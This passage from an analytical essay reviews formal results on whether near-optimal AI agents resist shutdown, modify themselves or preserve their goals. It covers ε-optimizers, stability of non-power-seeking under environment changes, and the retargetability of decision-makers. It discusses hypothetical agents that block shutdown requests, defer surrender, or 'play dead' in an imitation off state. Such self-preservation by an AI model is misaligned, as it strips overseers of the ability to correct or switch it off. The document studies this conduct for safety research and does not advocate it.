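For a fixed problem, near-optimal choices approach the optimal set as ε falls to zero, so if a highly capable agent has a much smaller ε, it has less room to deviate. How small ε must be to rule out a particular deviation depends on how unlikely the deviation is and how far in the future it would occur.

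The earliest shutdown date under policy (a) moves later only slowly as ε shrinks. The robot can schedule its own shutdown for step 459 with ε = 1, step 917 with ε = 0.01, and step 1,375 with ε = 0.0001. Each hundredfold reduction in ε delays the earliest date by about 458 steps. An agent with ε = 0.0001 can also always accept an immediate request that has a one-in-a-million chance of coming. But if the same ε applies in every state, the agent accepts that request, when it comes, with probability at most one in a million. The reply is therefore much stronger for an agent that is near-optimal in every state.

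There is some reason to think that greater capability brings that kind of near-optimality. Singh and Yee, in *Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, present a result by Bertsekas that rules out arbitrarily bad performance from small errors in an agent's value estimates. Kakade and Langford quote a bound of this type. Suppose an agent's estimates of a policy's value are off by at most e in every state, and the agent always takes the action that looks best according to them. Then, from any state, it does worse than that policy by at most 2γe/(1 − γ). For the optimal policy with γ = 0.99, the bound is 198e. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 in every state, the estimates must be accurate to about 0.005 on a scale of 100. That is demanding, but the bound shrinks in proportion to the error.

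The difficulty is the condition "in every state". Kakade and Langford point out that performance measured from the starting state is insensitive to improvements in unlikely states, even when the agent needs those improvements to do well. In their example, an agent must cross a row of 50 states to reach a goal, and two of its three actions move it backwards. An agent that picks actions at random needs about 10^15 steps, on average, to reach the goal. Until then, nothing in its experience shows that any action is better than another.

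Their explanation uses the identity in the other direction. The gap in value between the optimal policy and the agent's policy is also proportional to the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions, measured against the agent's policy, over the states the optimal policy visits. An agent that learns from its own experience instead sees the states its own policy visits, so it may find no worthwhile improvement in any of them and still be far from optimal. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch", and they propose starting the agent in a wide spread of states during training.

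An agent may rarely encounter shutdown requests while it learns. If so, its excellent average performance is weak evidence about the value gap when a request arrives. The gap may be smaller for an agent that plans afresh from its current state, since its planning skill may carry over to rare states. So the reply needs evidence that the agent is competent in the situation in question, which a small ε measured from the start does not provide.

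### Very large losses

Another reply is that an agent that accepts shutdown may lose everything it would have achieved afterwards, and if that is enormous, even a tiny probability of accepting should make its expected loss larger than near-optimality allows.

How often a near-optimal agent can accept a request that would end its future depends on whether its slack, ε, grows with the stakes. Suppose the agent's future is worth a billion and accepting would lose all of it. If ε is fixed at 1 on the same scale, the agent can accept with probability at most one in a billion. If ε is instead 1% of the future's value, it is ten million, and the agent can accept up to 1% of the time.

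An agent's shortfall from the optimum could plausibly be either a fixed amount or a proportion of the stakes. On the account that Grace reconstructs, an agent stops improving its choices when the gain is no longer worth the effort. If that effort is a fixed amount of thinking time, the shortfall is fixed too, and it becomes negligible as the stakes rise. If the agent instead misjudges every large quantity by a few percent, its shortfall grows with the quantities. Such an agent can still rank an option worth a billion above one worth nothing, because an error of a few percent is too small to reverse the order. It is most likely to go wrong when both options are worth nearly a billion, as happens when someone else would carry on most of the agent's work.

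The reply also assumes that achieving the goal depends on this particular agent. The warehouse robot gives up only 0.1 because its replacement finishes the count almost as reliably. The reply is strongest for an agent whose goal nobody else would pursue, because shutdown forfeits almost everything. Even then, an agent that only has to be near-optimal as measured from the start can accept a loss that is unlikely or heavily discounted. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the future rewards an agent loses are worth at most 100 at the time of the loss, and at most about 1 when measured from 459 steps earlier.

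### Keeping one's goals

Resisting shutdown is one instrumental behavior. Another is keeping one's present goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the current ones. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem about exact maximizers in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

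In their model, an agent receives a signal from its environment after each action, and its beliefs assign probabilities to these signals. It earns a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step. One part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy the agent will use at the next step. In a variant, the second part selects the agent's next utility function instead. The agent can make any modification at any time, which overstates the abilities of real agents. Neither its utility nor its beliefs about the world depend directly on whether it has modified itself, so the model contains no penalty for self-modification.

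Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates how a modification will change the agent's later behavior and judges the future by the agent's current utility function. For example, a chess program might find a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the program judges the future by whichever utility function it will then have, this is a perfect move, because it no longer has to win to get utility. If it judges the future by its current utility function, which values winning, the move is terrible. An exact maximizer that meets both conditions has no reason to change its behavior for the worse, and they prove that every optimal policy for such an agent is essentially non-modifying along the histories it actually produces.

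Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens to this result when the agent only almost maximizes expected utility. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice has expected discounted utility at most ε below the best available. The definition applies to one history at a time, where a history is the full record of the agent's actions and observations so far. Their main theorem requires the condition only for the empty history, before the agent has acted or observed anything.

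The theorem limits how much value the agent can lose, in expectation, at step t, compared with what it would obtain from then on if it went back to its initial policy. The limit is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The proof resembles the calculation for policy (a). If the agent expects to lose δ at step t, that loss is discounted to γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. An ε-optimizer can lose at most ε at step 1, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The other term, 1/(1−γ), is the most that any agent can lose, because utility is at most 1 per step.

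With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the limit grows from 1 at the first step to 2.7 after 100 steps, 20 after 300 steps and 100 after 459. These match the percentages in the last column of the table because both calculations divide the same budget by the same discount. Heavier discounting speeds up the growth. With γ = 0.9, an agent can obtain at most 10, and one that starts within 1% of this can lose everything after 44 steps.

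Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent can come within a factor γ of the limit. In their example, the agent chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. Its first policy takes the good action and selects a successor that does the same, and so on until a fixed step. From then on, every policy takes the worthless action. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the switch comes after 459 good actions. The agent behaves as it does under policy (a), but the switch happens through its choice of successors.

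The limit applies to the average over possible histories, and in a single unlucky history the loss can come much sooner. Tětek and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that first sends one of two signals, the rarer with probability ε(1 − γ). An agent can plan to take the worthless action forever after the rare signal. (Their text attaches the worthless action to the common signal, but the example works only with the rare one.) For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the rare signal has a probability of 1% and the agent then loses 99, so its expected loss is 0.99, just below ε. Reducing ε makes the rare signal less likely, but the agent still loses 99 when it occurs.

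The abstract describes this as a danger of self-modification, but a fixed policy that counts its steps and gives up at step 459 deteriorates in the same way without ever modifying itself. Because a policy in this model can depend on the whole history, self-modification seems to add little to the mathematics. Tětek and colleagues draw a contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves. That contrast holds if those agents are near-optimal in every state, and the paper's informal description of an ε-optimizer does require a small loss "in any situation they could get into". But an agent that meets this standard never deteriorates beyond ε, whether or not it modifies itself. Self-modification does offer a reason why near-optimality in every state might fail. If a decision procedure keeps an agent's losses small only while it is running, the agent loses that protection when it replaces the procedure.

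### Why mistaken knowledge does not compound

Tětek and colleagues compare ε-optimizers with agents that optimize perfectly but have a slight error in their utility function, discount factor or beliefs about the environment. For each type of error, the possible loss does not grow with time.

A perfect optimizer never accepts a loss by its own estimates, however small. Suppose its estimate of every policy's value, in every history, is within e of the truth. It then loses at most 2e, by the same argument as for the robot with a slightly different utility function. This bound holds in every history because the agent optimizes again at every step using the same nearly correct information. Such an agent would decline to schedule a surrender for step 459 because it would see a loss of 0.99, whereas an ε-optimizer can accept that loss.

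If the utility of each step is off by at most ε, the loss in value is at most 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, the loss is at most 1, whether value is measured from step 1 or from step 10,000.

But a loss that does not grow can still be very large. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01 at each step, the bound on the loss is about 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. An error in the discount factor can be just as serious. At γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps are worth slightly more than all later steps together, so the agent prefers 69 good steps followed by nothing to 69 empty steps followed by good ones forever. If the correct factor is 0.999, this choice loses about 867 out of a maximum possible value of 1,000.

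How much the main theorem matters depends on why the designers discount future rewards. If they care only about discounted value, later deterioration is harmless, because by definition the agent loses at most ε. But if they discount only because long-range planning is too hard to compute, they still care how the agent behaves in later steps, and an agent with nearly optimal discounted value may become useless to them.

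Tětek and colleagues stress that the theorem describes a worst case and does not imply that ε-optimizers will deteriorate this badly. Their model places no restrictions on self-modification and gives humans no way to correct the agent. It also allows an error of size ε wherever that does the most damage, while real errors might be spread more evenly. They suspect that other realistic models would give similar results over long periods, but they leave the analysis of random optimization errors to future work. They do analyze random errors in the agent's knowledge. When the errors in utility are random, for example, their lower estimate of the average loss is a quarter of the worst case. They have no comparable result for imperfect optimization, so they show that an almost-maximizer can abandon its goals but not how often one would.

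## Theorems on shutdown when the environment changes slightly

In the examples so far, a near-optimal agent may accept shutdown when resisting is best, or refuse it when accepting is best. In some other environments, every near-optimal policy shuts down. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna prove that, under certain conditions, this property still holds after small changes to the environment. Their motivation is that developers test an agent in one setting and deploy it in a slightly different one, and want to know whether an agent that lets itself be switched off in the first will also do so in the second.

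### Safe states and expected time to shutdown

The model is an MDP with a set of safe states, which the agent cannot leave once it has entered. The simplest safe set is a single "off" state. The modeler can also be stricter, for example by counting a shutdown as safe only if the agent has not created other agents to carry on its work.

In this paper, a policy is ε-optimal if its value is less than ε below the optimal value in every state. An MDP is (N,ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average from any starting state.

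The robot from the previous section earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and its designers give it a reward of 100.5 for accepting shutdown. If it can accept at any step, refusing forever loses 0.5 compared with accepting immediately. At ε = 0.25, a near-optimal robot cannot refuse forever, but it can accept with a probability of only about 1% at each step, so that it works for 100 steps on average before shutdown. The process is therefore (100, 0.25)-safe. At ε = 0.4 the average rises to 400 steps, and at ε = 0.5 or more the process is not (N, ε)-safe for any finite N.

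### The bisimulation metric

To say that two environments are similar, we need a measure of distance between them. Computer scientists call two states bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. This all-or-nothing relation breaks as soon as one probability changes in the tenth decimal place. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, replaced it with a distance that grows gradually with such differences:

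d(s,s′) = max over actions a of { c_R·|R(s,a) − R(s′,a)| + c_T·W(P(s,a), P(s′,a)) }.

R(s,a) is the reward for taking a in s, and P(s,a) is the probability distribution over the next state. The positive weights c_R and c_T add up to 1, with c_T at least γ. W is the transport distance between two probability distributions. If we picture each distribution as piles of sand on the states, W is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where the work of moving a grain from u to v is d(u,v). The definition is recursive because d appears on both sides. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are close. Ferns and colleagues obtain d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

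The best obtainable value V cannot differ much between states that are close in this metric. With c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, the theorem is

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s,s′)/(1 − γ).

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance. Ferns and colleagues prove the bound by computing V one step further ahead at a time. If the bound holds for a given number of steps, then with one more step the two values differ by at most the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in expected future value. Moving probability from u to v changes the expected future value by at most d(u,v)/(1 − γ) per unit moved, so the whole rearrangement changes it by at most W/(1 − γ). Adding the two parts again gives at most d(s,s′)/(1 − γ).

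If one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another gives 0.9, then with γ = 0.99 their values are 100 and 90. The distance between the states is 0.1, so the bound on the difference in their values is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, which is exact.

The metric does not limit how much the best action can change. If the designers cut the robot's reward for accepting shutdown from 100.5 to 99.5, its running state moves by only 0.01 in the metric, and its best value drops from 100.5 to 100. But the best policy switches from accepting at once to never accepting. The maximum theorem permits the same kind of jump.

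Gunter and colleagues compare whole MDPs using a distance that Song and colleagues proposed in 2016. The same formula gives the distance between states from different MDPs, and the distance between the MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either one to its nearest counterpart in the other.

### The stability theorem

Theorem 5.7 of the paper shows that every (N,ε)-safe MDP has a radius r such that any MDP less than r away from it is (N+1, ε/2)-safe, provided that the second MDP's safe states are isolated. Isolated means that every other state is more than √r away from them. With a small enough r, N+1 can be replaced by any number above N, and ε/2 by any number below ε.

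The proof first merges bisimilar states. If the change is smaller than half the smallest distance between the merged states, each state in the new environment has exactly one counterpart in the old one. Small changes shift all values only slightly, so a policy that loses less than ε/2 in the new environment loses less than ε in the old one. By assumption, such a policy reaches a safe state in the old environment within N steps.

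The remaining step is to show that the policy takes about as long in the new environment. The amount of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, totals at most about r, so when states are more than √r apart, no transition probability can change by more than about √r. For small enough r, that adds at most one step to the expected time. Without isolation, an equally small change in the environment could move more probability from a safe state to one that only resembles it.

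The written proof has a gap when an environment contains duplicate states. To merge duplicates, Gunter and colleagues change the policy so that it acts identically in all of them, copying the action from the one with the longest wait until shutdown. They state that the new policy is still ε-optimal, but it may not be. Suppose an agent is in one of two identical rooms, and in each it can shut down for a reward of 1 or walk to the other room for no reward. With γ = 0.9, a policy that walks from the first room to the second and then shuts down loses 0.1. The first room has the longer wait, so its action is copied into both, and the agent walks back and forth forever and never collects the reward. The theorem's conclusion still holds in this example, so the gap may be repairable. It doesn't arise when neither environment contains duplicates or near-duplicates, but the paper's own illustration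 of a small change is a state that splits in two, which creates them.

### How much the premise assumes

The theorem preserves existing safety. It assumes that every policy losing less than ε, including careless ones, shuts down in bounded time from every state. This assumption fails for every ε in the original warehouse, where resisting is slightly better than complying. It also fails for the robot that earns 1 per step and gets nothing for accepting.

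In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, near-optimal policies approach optimal ones as ε shrinks. So if every optimal policy is certain to shut down eventually, the premise holds for some small enough ε. The hard part is having a goal for which shutting down is better than carrying on by a useful margin.

Such goals seem to be unusual. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) build on results showing that most reward functions create incentives to seek power, and argue that these incentives are still likely in trained agents under some simplifying assumptions. Theorem 5.7 gives no guarantee for an agent with such incentives.

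Designers could try to satisfy the premise deliberately. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Gunter and colleagues mention a related design by Martin and colleagues, in which every reward is negative except in an inescapable "death" state, where it is zero. An optimal agent with these rewards heads for shutdown as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful. Gunter and colleagues' framework also covers agents that do some work first, as the robot with the 100.5 bonus might.

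Gunter and colleagues describe their approach as starting with an agent already known to be safe, perhaps for contingent reasons, and extending that confidence to a new setting. The approach also requires knowing the reward function that the agent nearly optimizes. If training gave the agent a goal other than the intended one, the theorem applies only to the goal it actually has.

### Playing dead

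The condition that safe states be isolated excludes environments with a state that looks almost like "off" but isn't. Gunter and colleagues show that they need this condition by constructing such an environment from any safe MDP with a single terminal state, where the agent stays forever and earns nothing.

They add a state in which the agent can "play dead". One action there earns a tiny reward δ and, with probability δ, returns the agent to some earlier state worth V. Otherwise the agent stays put. Every other action earns nothing and keeps it there. Finally, they redirect every transition that led to the terminal state to the new state.

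If the agent always takes the escape action, the value X of the new state satisfies X = δ + γ(1 − δ)X + γδV. Solving for X gives

X = δ(1 + γV)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Suppose the earlier state offers a job worth 10, so that V is about 10, and let γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001. Then X is 0.01/0.1009, or about 0.099, compared with 0 for the terminal state. The agent waits 1,000 steps on average before it escapes, so someone who watched the first hundred steps would probably conclude that it had shut down. The new state is about 0.01 from the terminal state in the bisimulation metric, and making δ smaller brings it as close as we like. For a change of this size, isolation would require a distance of about 0.1.

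Theorem 5.10 shows that the two MDPs are close, yet no nearly optimal policy in the new one ever reaches the safe state. This is correct, but it holds for every policy in the new MDP. The construction redirects every transition that led to the terminal state to an imitation of it, so even an agent that tries its hardest to shut down ends up there.

Gunter and colleagues suggest that one can describe the agent's behavior as deceptive, because it follows its old path, lies still for a long time and then returns. They compare it with computational evolution experiments in which digital organisms played dead. But the agent never chooses to fake a shutdown over a real one, and the model has no observer for it to deceive. The example seems closer to a faulty off switch, which leaves the agent able to restart if it keeps trying.

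The agent chooses whether to try the escape action. An exact maximizer always does, since X is positive, but an almost-maximizer may not. The paper requires δ to be below (1 − γ)ε/(10n), where n is the number of states in the original MDP. With the numbers above and at least two states, ε must be greater than 0.2. Lying still forever loses about 0.099, so it is ε-optimal. The proof's remark that nearly optimal policies return to the ordinary states infinitely often is therefore wrong for these numbers, unless "nearly optimal" means something much stricter than ε-optimal.

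A small change to the example lets the agent choose between real and imitation shutdown. Suppose the original environment has two actions that both finish the job and lead to the terminal state, and the new environment redirects only one of them to the imitation. The environments are still close. An exact maximizer always chooses the imitation, because it is worth 0.099 more at that point, while a policy that is ε-optimal for ε = 0.2 may choose either. The new environment isn't (N,ε)-safe for any N, so isolation is still necessary, and some of the policies that avoid shutdown could have chosen the real one. Even so, the agent in this model only prefers a state it can leave and doesn't try to mislead anyone.

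### Policies that do not change

The paper's second result concerns one fixed policy, such as a trained language model, which need not be near-optimal. Each state combines the model's internal representation of its input, a point in a high-dimensional space, with facts about the world that the model cannot observe. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce. Safety is now the probability that the policy eventually reaches a safe state from a given distribution of starting states.

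The main assumption limits how fast the model's output probabilities can change as the input representation changes. Neural networks trained by the usual methods satisfy this assumption, though the limit may be very large. A small change to the environment can shift the representations, the transition probabilities or both.

Under these conditions, a small change to the environment can abruptly raise the probability of shutdown but cannot abruptly lower it. If an agent is stuck forever in some state, giving that state any chance of leading to shutdown raises its probability of eventually shutting down from 0 to 1. A sufficiently small change cannot close off a route to shutdown, because transitions that had positive probability still have it.

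For small changes, the probability falls by at most εn · (1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)), where ε is the size of the change, n is the number of safe states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix among the states from which the agent can still reach safety. Roughly, λ is the long-run probability of staying among those states for another step. If λ = 0.99 and there is one safe state, the bound is 10,100 times the size of the change.

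The bound is very conservative in simple cases. Suppose an agent shuts down with probability 1% at each step and otherwise continues, so it is certain to shut down eventually. If we add a 0.1% chance per step of getting permanently stuck elsewhere, the probability of eventual shutdown falls to 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. The change to the environment has size 0.002 in the paper's measure, so the bound on the fall is 20, even though a probability can't fall by more than 1. The measure adds up changes over all states and actions, so for a language model with an enormous number of possible inputs, many tiny changes could make the bound useless.

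This second result suits the developers' problem better, because they can run a model many times in a test environment and estimate how often it shuts down, without knowing its goals. But Gunter and colleagues point out that a more capable model may be better at telling tests from deployment. Its representations of the two would then move further apart, and the bound would weaken. Developers could at least detect this by measuring the distance.

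### How small a change, and how safe a result

Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted changes may be impractically small. In the robot example, with ε = 0.25, the theorem should ensure that all policies within 0.125 of the best still shut down after a small enough change. But if the designers cut the reward for accepting by 0.4%, from 100.5 to 100.1, refusing forever loses only 0.1, and the guarantee fails. That change has a distance of 0.004, so r must be at most 0.004 here. For comparison, the running state and the off state are about 1 apart.

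The expected time to shutdown can also be very sensitive to small changes in the environment. The paper approximates it by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ plays the same role as λ for a fixed policy. If the expected time is 100 steps, then ρ = 0.99, and raising ρ by 0.0001 adds one step. If it is 10,000 steps, raising ρ by 0.00000001 has the same effect.

Later work on the metric helps quantify "sufficiently small". *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves bounds on how well a policy from one MDP performs in another, though it does not study shutdown. If the two MDPs have the same states and rewards, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a shift of 0.0001 in the transition probabilities can change a policy's value by up to 0.99. This is nearly what the robot in the previous section lost by accepting shutdown with probability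 0.0001 at every step. An argument that depends on a margin of ε = 1 therefore works only if the probabilities change by no more than about 0.0001.

Tao and colleagues also tested Song and colleagues' distance measure on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, and it failed to bound the loss from transferring a policy. Their own bound, which multiplies the distance by 2/(1 − γ), always held. This does not refute Theorem 5.7, which only requires the distance to be small enough and never uses it directly as a limit on the loss. But developers shouldn't read the raw distance as an estimate of how much worse an agent will do.

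All of these bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the value bounds to total and average reward, where the discounted bounds give no information. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids some difficulties by assuming, for its perturbation bounds, that a change alters transition probabilities but not which transitions are possible. That would exclude the playing-dead construction, which adds a state and removes every route to the real off switch.

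The metric also depends on the scale of the rewards, a weakness that Gunter and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 changes no decision, but the new MDP is far from the old one under the metric. They sketch a way to rescale the rewards before comparing them, and leave it for future work. The distance also takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

Even where the guarantee holds, (N,ε)-safety can offer little protection in practice. The robot with the 100.5 bonus is (100, 0.25)-safe, but a near-optimal version may ignore its operators for 100 steps on average and could do damage in that time. Any MDP also becomes formally safe if every transition has a one-in-N chance of ending in the off state, whatever the agent does. A robot that blocks every shutdown request would therefore meet the definition with N = 10,000 if it had a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking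 down at each step.

The requirement to shut down with probability 1 is too strict in other cases, since a language model gives almost every output some tiny probability. Gunter and colleagues suggest replacing their definition with a stronger one, such as Carey and Everitt's "shutdown instructability" (2023). It requires an agent to shut down whenever someone asks, to ensure that someone asks when continuing would do more harm than good, and to cause no harm by shutting down. Gunter and colleagues leave open whether a result like Theorem 5.7 holds for that definition.

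## Whether shutdown avoidance survives as a tendency among non-maximizers

If we know an agent's goal, we can calculate how much it loses by shutting down and compare that loss with ε. Nobody knows what goals future artificial agents will have, so researchers have instead asked how many of an agent's possible goals are better served by avoiding shutdown. The first theorems concerned exact maximizers. Later ones cover agents that choose in other ways, including some almost-maximizers.

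### What "most" means

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. The agent controlling him can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so an exact maximizer survives in four of the six cases.

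*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* generalizes this count to MDPs. Each reward function has a set of versions, made by reassigning its rewards to different states in every possible way. "Most" reward functions favor action A over action B if, in every such set, at least as many versions make A better than B as make B better than A.

This is true when the futures available after A include a copy of the futures available after B. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two rooms that it can never leave. It can settle in either of two spots in the right-hand room but in only one in the left-hand room, where it can also move back and forth between two spots. If we relabel the left-hand spots as right-hand ones, every left-hand future becomes a right-hand future. So whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes right the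 better choice. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so left can't be the better choice for more reward functions than right is.

Exact copies like this are rare in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues need a weaker condition for agents that maximize long-run average reward, because only where the agent ends up matters. An agent that is shut down can end up only in the off state. If there is at least one other state where the agent could settle, the count cannot favor shutdown, and if there are two or more, the count goes against shutdown for some reward functions. They conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they could.

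The same paper qualifies this result in two ways. First, the result concerns where agents end up, so a robot may still pause in a place where it would not stay. Second, the action that leads to more power is not always the one that is optimal for most reward functions. In one small environment with independent, uniformly distributed rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3.

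The definition of "most" also ignores ties, which matters a great deal for almost-maximizers. Suppose an agent could end up in any of 100 states or be switched off, and one of these 101 outcomes has a reward of 0 while the rest have a reward of 1. There are 101 versions of this goal, one for each possible bad outcome. If the bad outcome is being switched off, the agent must avoid shutdown. In the other 100 versions, shutdown is as good as anything else. Avoiding shutdown is strictly better in one version and strictly worse in none, so "most" versions favor it in the technical sense, even though a perfect maximizer could shut down in 100 of the 101.

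### Power for agents that know only some of their options

Appendix C of the paper relaxes optimality only in the definition of power. The relaxed definition averages the value the agent would obtain with the best policy it knows about, rather than the best obtainable value. The counting theorems still concern optimal policies, so the appendix does not show that most goals lead an imperfect agent to avoid shutdown.

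It does show that imperfection can change which states are powerful. In its example, an agent goes left or right and then picks one of an enormous number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, two particular actions each lead to their own end state, and all the others lead to a third. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of k end states is worth k/(k+1) on average, so a perfect planner has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so its power on the right is only 1/2, and it does better to go left. Similarly, an agent can't benefit from blocking its off switch if it has no idea how to do so.

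### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality from the theorems. They treat a decision procedure as a function that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if a fixed swap turns every parameter that makes death more likely than survival into one that makes survival more likely than death.

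If n different swaps do this and never produce the same result twice, then at least n times as many versions of the parameter favor survival as favor death. The proof is the same matching argument as before, with n versions favoring survival matched to each one favoring death. In the Pac-Man example, we can swap the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple, which gives n = 2 and the count of 4 to 2. With 500 fruits, at least 500 times as many versions would favor survival as death.

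Their theorem applies to any procedure whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the set of surviving options contains n copies of the set of fatal ones. This includes agents that pick the worst option, agents that pick at random, and satisficers, which choose at random among all options that are good enough. It also includes Boltzmann choosers, which err more often when an error loses less, and whose choices become more random as their "temperature" T (1/β in the earlier formula) rises.

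The following table gives the probability that each kind of agent survives in the Pac-Man example. Each of the three columns for the utility of death covers two of the six cases.

| Agent | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximizer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann chooser, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.00 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann chooser, T = 10 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 2/3 |
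| Chooses at random among options within 5 of the best | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Dies whenever death is within 5 of the best | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The satisficer in the fourth row is more likely to survive than to die in 2 of the 6 cases and equally likely to do either in the other 4. Turner and Tadepalli say that two-thirds of the cases strictly favor survival for all the rules they tabulate. That is correct for the maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann chooser, but for the satisficer the share is one-third. Their theorem still holds, because the number of cases favoring survival (2) is more than twice the number favoring death (0).

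The first four averages are equal by symmetry. A rule that considers only utilities chooses each outcome equally often when averaged over all six assignments, and the agent survives in two of the three outcomes. Choosing an outcome uniformly at random would give the same average. So the two-thirds figure depends on how many outcomes involve survival, not on how well the agent pursues its goal.

If all we know about an agent is that it has one of these six utility functions, each equally likely, and follows one of the first four rules, we should expect it to survive with probability 2/3. If we also learn that death is worth 5 to it, the probability depends only on which rule it follows. The exact maximizer certainly survives, while the satisficer survives with probability 1/2.

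If we know only that the agent is near-optimal, we don't know even the average. The agents in the last two rows both stay within 5 of the best value in every case, but the one in the last row dies in 4 of the 6. The theorem does not cover that agent because its choice depends on which option is death, not only on utilities. An ε of 5 is half the range here, which is hardly near-optimal, but with utilities of 10, 9.9 and 0 the same thing happens at ε = 0.1. An agent might choose this way because complying with a shutdown request is its default, for example, or takes less effort than resisting.

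### Goals for which shutdown loses more than ε

For almost-maximizers, a more useful measure is the share of goals for which shutting down loses more than ε in value. An ε-optimal agent with such a goal cannot shut down immediately with probability 1, whatever rule it follows.

Suppose an agent chooses between a permanent off state and m other permanent states, and its reward in each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is the best choice for a share 1/(m+1) of goals and within ε of the best for a share (1 − ε^(m+1))/(m+1) + ε, which is almost exactly ε more. With 100 other states, shutdown is best for about 1% of goals and within 0.01 of the best for about 2%. Even the near-maximizers most inclined to shut down could therefore be certain to do so for only about 2% of goals, so under these assumptions near-maximizers avoid shutdown almost as strongly as maximizers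 do.

This result depends mostly on its assumptions, however. If the goal is to avoid a single bad ending, shutdown loses no value in 100 of 101 versions. The warehouse robot's goal is for somebody to finish the count, and many endings satisfy it almost equally well, including the one in which the robot is off and a replacement has taken over. Assuming that rewards vary independently from state to state rules out goals like these almost entirely. The calculation also concerns an immediate choice, and an agent whose near-optimality is measured only from the start has more room to accept shutdown later or in unlikely circumstances.

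### Learning algorithms that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to strengthen as learning algorithms improve. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items while avoiding traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards for items cannot make it go anywhere else.

Now suppose that a better algorithm can also explore three further rooms. The first room contains a key, and the others contain a sword. If the two items have different positive rewards, the trained agent stays in the first room when the key is worth more and leaves when the sword is, so developers can change its behavior by swapping the rewards. If developers can train an algorithm for many tasks, they can usually redirect its final behavior in this way, so usefulness and retargetability tend to go together. In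 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that the agents of the time were not dangerous because they could not learn the complicated actions that resisting shutdown would require.

This argument applies to outcomes, and it can reverse for agents that care about actions. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first action is to climb down a ladder. If an agent attaches rewards directly to its five possible actions, at least four times as many versions of it will choose one of the other four actions and die as will climb down and survive. An agent that attaches rewards to the final screen will usually climb down, because it can reach far more screens if it stays alive. So to predict shutdown avoidance by counting versions, we need to know what the agent's goals are about.

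Turner and Tadepalli list some situations in which their results are not concerning, such as when the agent's goals agree with human interests or when its decisions aren't retargetable.

### Goals that training leaves open

Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the one they trained it with. Krakovna and Kramar try to account for both facts. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they model as a reward function of its own. The possible goals are all those under which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal.

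One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level therefore behave identically in training. When experimenters move the coin, the trained agent ignores it and runs to the end.

In their theorem, the agent reaches a new state from which it can never return to the states it saw in training, and it can either shut down or do something else. The training data don't constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards always produces another goal consistent with training. Shutdown leads to a state that the agent visits once, while other actions lead to states that it can visit repeatedly.

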